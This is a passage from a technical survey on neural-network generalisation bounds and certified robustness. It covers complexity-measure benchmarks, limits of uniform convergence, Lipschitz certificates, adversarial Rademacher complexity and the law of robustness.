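In a much larger comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and computed more than 40 measures. The networks differed in seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, and the strength of dropout and weight decay, two common ways of preventing overfitting. They stopped training every network at the same loss, so none looked complex merely because it had trained longer.

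They score a measure using Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, they check whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For example, if three networks have measures 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 2%, 5% and 4%, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the score is 1/3.

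A high score can be misleading. In these experiments, a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random would score 0.362, because depth affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compare networks that differ in only one setting, and average the scores over all seven settings. On this stricter scale, the depth-only measure scores 0.11.

Many norm-based measures did badly, and some correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so larger norms went with smaller gaps. The product of spectral norms, the main factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound, had a very strong negative correlation. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that the path norm had a positive correlation. Sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures did best overall.

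*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* reports that combining sharpness with a norm still gave scores of only 0.360 for expected sharpness and 0.398 for worst-case sharpness. A score of 0.398 means about 70% of pairs were ordered correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object to the averaging in their paper *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). If a theory predicts the effect of width correctly but gets the effect of depth backwards, a good average hides a failure that should count against the theory. They score each measure by its worst result over a family of experimental changes, such as doubling the width while keeping everything else fixed.

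"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) evaluates 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, drawn from thousands trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. For every measure, there was at least one change in these settings after which it always wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink.

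This is a harsh standard, since a single bad case outweighs any number of good ones. Dziugaite and colleagues use it as a starting point for finding where each measure fails. When they varied one setting at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. All the measures had difficulty predicting the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in a large share of cases.

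A measure can correctly rank networks by how well they generalise without being the reason they do. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine. Its error bound grows with the length of the learned weight vector, but doubling that vector after training leaves every prediction the same. The length is informative only because the learner finds the shortest vector that meets the margin constraints, so a long one indicates that the data were hard to separate. With a different learner, a long vector may not indicate this.

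Researchers still use norm-based measures to compare networks. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes norms divided by the 10th-percentile margin in its benchmark. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, recommends treating them as diagnostics rather than tight guarantees.

### When no bound on a whole class can work

Some of the failures might come from the type of proof. Every bound based on covering numbers or Rademacher complexity limits the gap for all functions in a class at once, an approach known as uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that uniform convergence can fail even if we restrict the class to classifiers that the learner produces.

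For example, suppose the first coordinate of each input is y/20, where y = ±1 is the label. The other 100,000 coordinates are Gaussian noise and form a vector of length about 1. The learner sums yᵢxᵢ over 100 training examples and uses the result as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

On a new example, the first coordinate contributes 100/20² = 0.25 to the margin, and the noise typically changes this by only about 0.03, so the test error is practically zero. The training examples have margins of about 1.25 because the weight vector also includes each example's noise, which adds its own squared length to that example's margin.

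Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the first coordinate and the label, gives a sample exactly as likely as the original. But the learned classifier gives the reversed examples margins of about 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so it gets all of them wrong. Any class that contains the learner's output for most samples therefore includes a classifier with a test error of nearly 0% and an error of 100% on a typical sample. No bound on the absolute gap between training and test error that holds for the whole class can be much below 100 percentage points, although the learner's actual gap is almost zero. The norm-based bound 2BR/(γ√m) for linear functions is about 1.8 here.

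*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) states the result more strongly, claiming that any uniform bound over a set fixed in advance must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise noise. This claim is too strong, because a set fixed in advance can be small, and a set with one function has a tiny gap. Memorising models also don't explain the result, since every classifier the learner is likely to produce in the example has a test error close to zero.

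In this example, a guarantee that limits only how far test error exceeds training error could still be small, because the classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on new data. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, suggest another approach, applying the bound to a simpler stand-in for the learned classifier. In our example, we could keep only the first weight. The resulting classifier belongs to a very small class and gives nearly every new input the same label as the original does. To prove that the two agree, however, we need to know something about the noise.

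Leroux and colleagues survey a third approach, which considers only the weights that the learner passes through during training. Up to constants, most of these bounds on the gap have the form

√( (complexity of the visited weights + dependence on the data + log(1/δ)) / m ).

The complexity can be a covering number, or a sum over the edges of the shortest tree that connects the visited weights. Since these weights depend on the training data, the bound must include a term for that dependence. Leroux and colleagues consider this term essentially impossible to compute for the optimisers used in practice.

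The newest bounds in the survey replace it with a stability assumption, which limits how much changing a few training examples can affect the loss. This makes the rate slower. Even if the stability constant is as small as 1/m, the tree-based bound is at least 4·m^(−1/3) for losses between 0 and 1, or 10 percentage points for 60,000 examples, before adding the term for the tree itself. The survey compares the bounds' assumptions and form but gives no values for trained networks, so it doesn't show whether any of them is below 1 in practice.

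### How far above 1 the bounds are

Gonon and colleagues extended the ℓ₁-path norm to modern architectures and computed the resulting bound for ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. The path norm would have to be about 10 or less for the bound to be informative, but it was 1.3 × 10^30. Dividing by the margin and counting errors didn't make the bound informative for any choice of margin.

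The path norm is huge partly because it adds up the absolute weight products of all paths, as if every path were active at once and none cancelled another. Gonon and colleagues also repeatedly pruned small weights from the network and retrained it. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen to about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on new images than the original. The norm can thus change by several orders of magnitude with little effect on the test error.

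The ℓ₂-path norm is much smaller, but it ranks deeper networks in the wrong order. It rises from 2 × 10^8 for ResNet50 to 9 × 10^10 for ResNet152, while the test error falls by about two percentage points.

Neyshabur and colleagues' own theorem on sharpness has a similar problem. It avoids an exponential dependence on depth by assuming, among other things, that neighbouring layers don't largely cancel each other. A number μ measures this, and in a ten-layer network with 1,000 units per layer, trained on MNIST, they found μ to be at least 1/4. But the simplified bound contains the term

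√( k² · (number of weights) / (μ⁴·σ²·m) ),

where σ sets the relative size of the noise. With ten million weights, m = 60,000, μ = 1/4 and σ = 1, this term is about 2,000. Parameter counting gives about 40 for the same network, without constants and logarithms.

### A bound below 1 that does not hold

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) report error bounds below 100% for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. They divide the inputs into 200 cells, and their bound is the training error plus a term that depends only on how many training images fall into each cell. The bounds lie between 40% and 56% when the cells are placed randomly. The lowest bound is 30% when the cells are built from the ImageNet validation images, for a network with a test error of 20%.

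The added term doesn't depend on the network. With randomly placed cells, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, so the bound ranks them by training error alone. The network with the lowest bound has a higher test error than 18 of the other 29.

A more serious problem is that the bound fails for random labels. Suppose we give the same images random labels from the 1,000 classes and train a network to memorise them. Its training error is zero and the cells contain as many images as before, so the bound guarantees a test error of at most about 37%. The actual test error would be 99.9%. The theorem is meant to hold for any distribution and any network, including one fitted to the data, so it cannot be correct as stated.

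The proof goes wrong when it fixes the network and then treats the training images as fresh draws, even though the network was fitted to them. The argument works for a network chosen without using those images, but then Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the gap by 0.12 percentage points at the same 95% confidence.

Than and Phan also find a correlation of 0.986 across six networks between the test error and a quantity that combines a network's errors in the individual cells. They used error rates from the ImageNet validation set. A weighted sum of errors on held-out images will naturally follow the error on held-out images, so the correlation is little evidence for the theory.

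### What a valid bound has to use

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, when a network has enough capacity to fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned network, including a norm-based one, can be close to the true error for every learner and every distribution.

We can see why with the random black-and-white images from earlier. Suppose a coin flip determines the correct label of each possible image. One learner has all these labels built in, so it returns a classifier with zero test error. Another has none built in, so it memorises 60,000 training labels and guesses at random on every other image. Its test error is about 50%.

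In both cases the training set looks random, the classifier fits it perfectly, and the classifier's other labels look like coin flips. Every combination of training set and classifier is equally likely in both cases. A bound that uses only the training set and the classifier can't distinguish the two learners, so to be valid it has to be about 50% or more for both, even though one of them makes no errors.

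A valid bound can still be small for some networks if it favours them in advance, as a PAC-Bayes bound does through its prior. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that optimising such a bound numerically can bring it below 1, but the guarantee covers a network with random noise in its weights, not the trained network. Compression works similarly, because few networks have a short description. Than and Phan report that Lotfi and co-authors obtained bounds below 1 for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 in 2024 by combining compression, rounding of the weights and fine-tuning. These bounds apply to the compressed models, not the originals.

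Another option is to restrict the training method. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example can influence the result much. A PAC-Bayes prior normally has to be independent of the training data, but a privately trained network depends on its data so weakly that it can serve as the centre of the prior, with a correction to the bound. The resulting bounds are below 1 for MNIST networks that have more parameters than training examples, without compressing the network.

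## Guaranteeing robustness without dependence on dimension

The bounds so far limit how often a classifier is wrong on new inputs. A Lipschitz constant also guarantees that no small change to a given input can alter the prediction. This guarantee holds in any dimension and needs no training examples or assumption about the distribution. The dimension can still matter if we measure the size of the change differently, or if we ask how many new inputs will have both a guarantee and the correct label.

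### The certified radius

If a classifier with two labels has a score f whose Lipschitz constant is at most L, then an input x lies at least |f(x)|/L from the decision boundary, as the first section showed. This distance is called a certified radius, because every input closer to x than this provably gets the same prediction as x. With a score of 0.6 and L = 2, the radius is 0.3, whether x has two coordinates or 150,528. A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a misclassified input with a score far from zero also has a large radius.

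The argument works for any distance. For the nearest-neighbour score g from the second section, |g(x)|/L is half the difference between the distances from x to the nearest positive and the nearest negative example. If the closest spam email is 2 edits away and the closest legitimate one is 9 edits away, the radius is 3.5, so no three edits can change the label.

With more than two labels, the network computes a vector of scores, and L limits how far this vector can move. If the vector moves by s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s, which happens when one entry rises and the other falls by the same amount. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is therefore

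margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. With scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 and L = 1, it is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, treat each competing label as a separate two-label problem and take the smallest radius. This can give a larger radius, because the difference between two particular scores may have a Lipschitz constant below √2·L.

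The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The two are equal if the score is the Euclidean distance to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Béthune and colleagues show that, among the most accurate classifiers, this score gives the largest certificates. But we cannot construct it, because we don't know where the most accurate boundary lies.

### Changing every pixel a little

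A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose an attacker may change each of them by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If all of them change by this amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

√3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

Changing each of d coordinates by r gives a Euclidean length of r·√d. A Euclidean certificate of radius 0.42 (108/255) therefore covers a change of 108 steps of 1/255 in one coordinate, but fewer than 2 steps if all 3,072 coordinates change. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 coordinates, a radius of 1 does not cover a change of one step in every coordinate. So the certificate is independent of dimension, but converting it to a per-pixel guarantee divides the radius by √d.

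We can avoid this conversion by bounding L directly for the maximum distance. For a linear function ⟨w, x⟩, the Lipschitz constant is then ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, which lies between the Euclidean length of w and √d times that length. The full factor of √d appears only if the weights are evenly spread over all the coordinates.

### Computing a bound on L

A certificate is valid only if L is a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Computing that constant exactly is NP-hard, and the product of spectral norms is often far too large. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) compares several bounds between these extremes.

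In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear apart from a constant, and we can compute its Lipschitz constant. The largest value over all patterns of active units is an upper bound on L. But a network with 200 hidden units has 2^200 patterns, or about 10^60, which is too many to check one by one.

Combettes and Pesquet give a bound that takes less computation. It multiplies some neighbouring matrices together before taking norms, so that their effects can cancel, and averages the results over all ways of grouping the layers. In the earlier example where the first matrix keeps only the first coordinate and the second matrix uses only the second coordinate, the true L is 0 and the product of norms is 1. Their bound is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5.

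One of Pintore and Després's own bounds replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies all the matrices and takes the norm of the result. In this example it gives the exact value, 0. It works for the maximum distance but not for Euclidean distance. For a network with one output and no additive constants, it equals the ℓ₁-path norm, which can be very large for deep networks, as the previous section showed.

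Other methods bound L by solving matrix inequalities, often during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports lowering the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. If the margins stayed the same, every certified radius would be 2.6 times as large.

### Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1

We can choose layers for which the product of norms is close to the true value of L, instead of bounding L after training. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is exactly 1 and it doesn't shrink the differences between inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such designs and point out that a certificate requires only one pass through the network.

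Hu and colleagues propose LipNeXt, a network that combines orthogonal matrices with operations that shift some features to neighbouring positions in the image. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Instead of ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, the network takes the absolute value of some coordinates. Training updates the orthogonal matrices with an approximate formula whose small errors could accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

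Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for LipNeXt and BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and co-authors. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
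|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial images | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial images | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial images | LipNeXt, 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
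| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14. BRONet reaches 37.6%, or 40.7% with artificial images. A second LipNeXt, trained for radius 1, has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison has a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

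Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without artificial images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set, and adding artificial images removed the problem.

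### Estimating robust error from held-out examples

The robust error at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or that a change of at most r can make it get wrong. The certified error, which is one minus the certified accuracy, is an upper bound on the robust error. Certificates need no data, but we need data to estimate how many new inputs will be classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

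The simplest way is to use examples that played no part in training. For each one, we check whether the prediction is correct and the certified radius is at least r. This gives a yes or no, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to ordinary errors. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured certified error is within

√( log(2/0.05) / (2 · 10,000) ) ≈ 0.014

of the true certified error with probability 95%. The dimension doesn't appear, and neither do the size of the network and its weights. A stronger result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same 0.014 for all radii at once.

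CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. LipNeXt's 68.6% at radius 0.28 therefore corresponds to a true certified accuracy between 67.2% and 70.0%, provided nobody used the test images to choose the network. BRONet's 67.4% lies within this range, so the ranking of the two networks at this radius is uncertain. If we test 1,000 networks and pick the best, the union bound increases the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

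Many robustness tests use attacks instead of certificates. An attack is a search for a small change that makes the classifier wrong. Each success proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failure may only mean that the search was too weak. On a given test set, the robust error is at least the share of inputs that are misclassified or successfully attacked, and at most the certified error.

### From margins to robust error

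If no held-out examples are available, we can turn an ordinary margin bound into a bound on the robust error. Changing an input by at most r lowers its margin by at most L·r, so the change cannot cause an error if the margin is above L·r. The robust error at radius r is therefore at most the probability that a new input has a margin of L·r or less. For several labels under Euclidean distance, L·r becomes √2·L·r.

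To bound this probability, we shift the ramp loss from the first section by L·r, so that it is 1 up to a margin of L·r and falls to 0 at L·r + γ. The slope is still 1/γ, so the proof in the fourth section needs no other change. With probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ share of training examples with margin below L·r + γ, plus 2R(F)/γ + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The robust error bound has the same complexity term as the ordinary error bound. For linear functions with weights of length at most 1, inputs of length at most 10, γ = 1 and m = 160,000, this term is 0.05. The ordinary error bound adds the share of training examples with margin below 1, and the robust error bound at r = 0.5 adds the share with margin below 1.5, so the two bounds differ only by the share of training examples with margins between 1 and 1.5.

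The same shift works for the norm-based bounds, though it requires the usual list of possible values for L if L is known only after training. If an ordinary bound is vacuous because of its complexity term, the robust bound is vacuous too.

### The complexity of worst-case scores

The margin bound assumes that an attack can lower every margin by the full L·r, although many networks are less steep near the data. We can instead work with the actual worst case at each example,

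f̃(x, y) = min over x′ within r of x of y·f(x′).

The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the class F̃ of these functions. It bounds the gap between the robust error on new data and the corresponding error on the training data, as R(F) does for ordinary error.

This gap can be large in practice. In adversarial training, the learner attacks each training example and fits the network to the altered inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network that reached 96% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on attacked test images.

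For the class of all Lipschitz functions, attacks barely change the complexity. The lowest score within distance r of x is a Lipschitz function of x with the same constant L. When x moves, the ball around it moves with it, and each score in the ball changes by at most L times the distance moved. The same holds for the highest score. More, Das and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Does Order Matter* to prove that, for squared loss, the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most 8 times that of the Lipschitz functions, so the rate m^(−1/d) stays the same.

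For linear functions, Yin and colleagues calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose an attack may change every coordinate by up to r. The most damaging change moves each coordinate by r against the sign of its weight, so

f̃(x, y) = y·⟨w, x⟩ − r·‖w‖₁.

We now ask how well these functions can match random signs σᵢ. The first part contributes R(F), because multiplying a random sign by a label yᵢ gives another random sign. The second part is the same for every example, so it contributes at most r·‖w‖₁·|Σσᵢ|/m, and |Σσᵢ| is at most √m on average. Therefore

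R(F̃) ≤ R(F) + r · (largest ‖w‖₁ in the class) / √m.

If the Euclidean length of w is at most B, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as B·√d, which happens when all the entries of w have the same absolute value. If ‖w‖₁ is at most B, the bound doesn't depend on d. In general, if the norm (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p) is at most B, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ is B·d^(1 − 1/p).

This extra term is unavoidable, up to a constant. Replacing an evenly spread w by −w leaves ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so for any random signs σᵢ we can choose between w and −w to make the first part of the sum non-negative. When the signs add up to a negative number, which happens about half the time, the second part is positive and equals r·‖w‖₁·|Σσᵢ|/m. Therefore R(F̃) is at least r·B·d^(1 − 1/p)/(2√2·√m).

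For weights of Euclidean length at most B, the factor √d is the same one that appeared when we converted between distances. An attack of Euclidean length r lowers the score by at most r times the length of w, so the extra term is rB/√m, which does not depend on d. For attacks on every coordinate, the factor √d remains, but it is mild compared with having d in the exponent. With d = 784, B = 1, r = 0.1 and m = 60,000, the extra term for these attacks is 0.011.

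Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They made versions with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's Euclidean length the same. For a fixed change per pixel, the robust gap grew with the number of pixels. But each fourfold increase in pixels halves the pixel values, so the same change per pixel is larger relative to the image. They also found that penalising ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap, and that a similar penalty helped a four-layer network, whose robustness they measured using attacks.

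Results other than Rademacher bounds also show that robustness can require more data. Yin and colleagues cite a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about distinguishing two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number proportional to √d.

### Deep networks under attack

The proof of Bartlett and colleagues' bound (section 6) approximates the weight matrices so that the outputs on the training inputs hardly change. Under attack, the inputs are no longer fixed, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights of all the layers. Mustafa and co-authors therefore covered the set of allowed changes with small balls. The number of balls grows exponentially with d, and their bound depends on the square root of its logarithm, which gives an additional factor of at least √(kd).

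Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, avoid this factor in two steps. First, they compare the worst-case losses of two networks on the same example. The network with the larger worst-case loss reaches it at some altered input x′. The other network's worst-case loss is at least its loss at x′, so the difference between the worst-case losses is no larger than the difference between the ordinary losses at x′. They therefore only need to show that the two networks have similar losses at every allowed input.

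The second step is to approximate each weight matrix W by a matrix that works for all these inputs. Let a be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W. By Maurey's lemma, some average of n matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of ±a, is within a/√n of W in Frobenius norm. For any input of length b, the outputs of W and its approximation then differ by at most ab/√n. In Xiao and colleagues' printed proof, the approximating matrix can depend on the input, but the same matrix has to work for all inputs. Applying the lemma to W itself, as here, fixes this without needing more matrices.

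Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the robust gap is

( R̃ / (γ√m) ) · Π‖Wᵢ‖₂ · ( Σ ( aᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where R̃ is the largest length of an altered input. For Euclidean attacks, R̃ is at most R + r, and for attacks on every coordinate it is at most R + r·√d. Yin and colleagues' lower bound for deep networks also contains a term proportional to r·√d, so the second case cannot be much better if we limit only the product of spectral norms.

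This matches the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound. Their published version replaces aᵢ with sᵢ, the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The difference can be large, although Xiao and colleagues consider it minor. For the three-layer network from the sixth section, with evenly spread weights and without the input term, the capacity is about 690,000 with sᵢ and 160 million with aᵢ.

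Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalisation is nearly identical. Their theorem shows only that two upper bounds are similar, and such bounds are usually vacuous for trained networks. The bounds don't explain why a network can be 96% accurate on attacked training images but only 47% accurate on attacked test images.

### The law of robustness

None of these bounds depends on how many parameters a network needs to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy labels takes many more parameters with a small Lipschitz constant than with a large one.

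Their theorem assumes that the distribution of inputs satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that every Lipschitz function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. More precisely, for some constant c, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) ).

Examples are the uniform distributions on a sphere and on a cube, scaled to a diameter of about 1. For d = 784 and c = L = 1, the score differs from its average by more than 0.1 on at most 4% of inputs, and by more than 0.2 on fewer than one in a million.

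Now suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and f has to match all of them exactly. If the average of f is at most 0, the score must be at least 1 above its average wherever the label is +1. For each such input, the probability of this is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About m/2 examples have this label, so for L well below √d the probability that f fits them all is roughly

exp( −md / (4cL²) ).

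If the average is positive, the same argument works for the examples labelled −1. By the union bound, a class of N functions is unlikely to contain any that fits the data unless log N is at least about md/(4cL²). For a class with p parameters, log N is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. A function that fits the labels must therefore have

L ≥ constant · √(md/p),

again up to logarithms. The full theorem covers approximate fits. If the noise in the labels has variance v and the mean squared training error is at most v − ε, then L is at least of order (ε/√v)·√(md/p). The parameters must affect the function smoothly, and their size may grow only like a power of m and d.

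With as many parameters as examples, L must be of order √d, or 28 for MNIST-sized images scaled to diameter 1. A constant L requires about md parameters, or 47 million for 60,000 images. That many parameters is also enough. Points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly more than 1 apart, unless there are extremely many of them. We can therefore use a function that has a cone of height yᵢ and radius ½ at each training input xᵢ and is zero elsewhere. It fits every label with L = 2 and takes m(d + 1) numbers to specify.

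The fourth section showed that in high dimensions a function can fit random labels and still have a small L. By the law of robustness, this takes about md parameters if the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a weaker lower bound on L, of order √(m/p) for functions with p parameters, which lacks the factor √d. Its bound of order m^(1/d), also from the fourth section, holds for any number of parameters.

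The constants limit what the law implies for a particular network. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version with explicit values,

L ≥ (ε/512) · √( md / (cQ) ),

where Q takes the place of p and the logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, the factor in front is about 1/5,000. The theorem also requires m·ε² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ), which for δ = 0.05 means 2.4 million examples.

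Bubeck and Sellke compare their law of robustness with experiments, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative. In adversarial training on MNIST by Madry and co-authors, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the effective dimension of the images is between 15 and 150, md is between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that good robust networks need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. This assumes 14 million images, and using the 1.28 million in the usual training set lowers the estimate to about 1 to 10 billion. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network falls in this range but has a certified accuracy of only 22.4% at radius 1. This is consistent with the law, which gives a number of parameters that is necessary but not sufficient.

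The law also applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. A learner that stops training before reaching this level can have a small L with fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke mention that early stopping reduces robust overfitting in experiments. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

### A law for classifiers

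Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the values of f, but a classifier uses only their sign, and rescaling the score changes L without changing any prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace L by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They assume isoperimetry and that every classifier in the class has a test error of at least ε, for example because the labels are noisy. If a classifier's training error is lower than the best test error in the class by at least ε, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order

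(1/ε) · √( p / (md) ),

where p ≥ m is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A second term of order 1/√d, up to a logarithm of 1/ε, matters only when p is close to m. The theorem also covers classifiers whose scores jump, such as networks with rounded weights and activations.

For infinite classes, the bound uses the average of |f(x)|/L instead, which is the average certified radius. This bound is the same up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting noisy labels with a large average certified radius therefore takes about md parameters.

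However, more parameters may not be enough to make a useful classifier robust. The signed distance to the boundary (negative on one side) has L = 1, so by isoperimetry it stays within about 1/√d of its average on most inputs. If both labels are common, this average must be close to zero, so the average distance to the boundary is of order 1/√d however many parameters we use. For example, if we classify 784-pixel images in the unscaled cube as darker or brighter than medium grey, uniformly random images are on average only 0.23 from the boundary, less than 1% of the cube's diameter.

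A classifier can still fit noisy labels and have a much larger average distance to the boundary, but only by giving nearly every new input the same label and using the other label only close to some training examples. If both labels are common and most inputs are far from the boundary, the data must form separate clusters. The law extends to such mixtures if each cluster satisfies isoperimetry.

In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, among networks with at least 99% training accuracy, wider ones had larger average distances to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance followed the test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. The researchers measured distances using attacks, which can overestimate the true distances, and their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had test accuracies of only about 50%. The results agree with the law but don't test its prediction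 that md parameters are necessary.

### From fitting noise to robust error

Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data as an open problem. More and colleagues address part of it for squared loss. If a function's training error is below the noise level v, it must do worse on new data, where its expected squared error is at least v. An attack of size r changes each score by at most L·r, so if L·r is small, the function also has a low robust training error. Its robust error on new data is still at least v, which leaves a gap of at least

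v − ( √(v − ε) + L·r )².

With v = 0.25, ε = 0.09 and L·r = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0475. Fitting noise therefore causes a robust generalisation gap even when the function is smooth.

More and colleagues combine this with their bound on the complexity of worst-case losses to get a lower bound on L. Over the whole class, they find the known order m^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, they get a lower bound that depends on r and conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale. But the terms with r come from the formula for the gap, which is the same for the whole class. For a fixed r > 0, the local bound approaches (√v − √(v − ε))/r as m grows, while m^(1/d) keeps increasing. The local bound therefore eventually becomes the weaker one, and functions that fit the noise still have to satisfy the bound of order m^(1/d).
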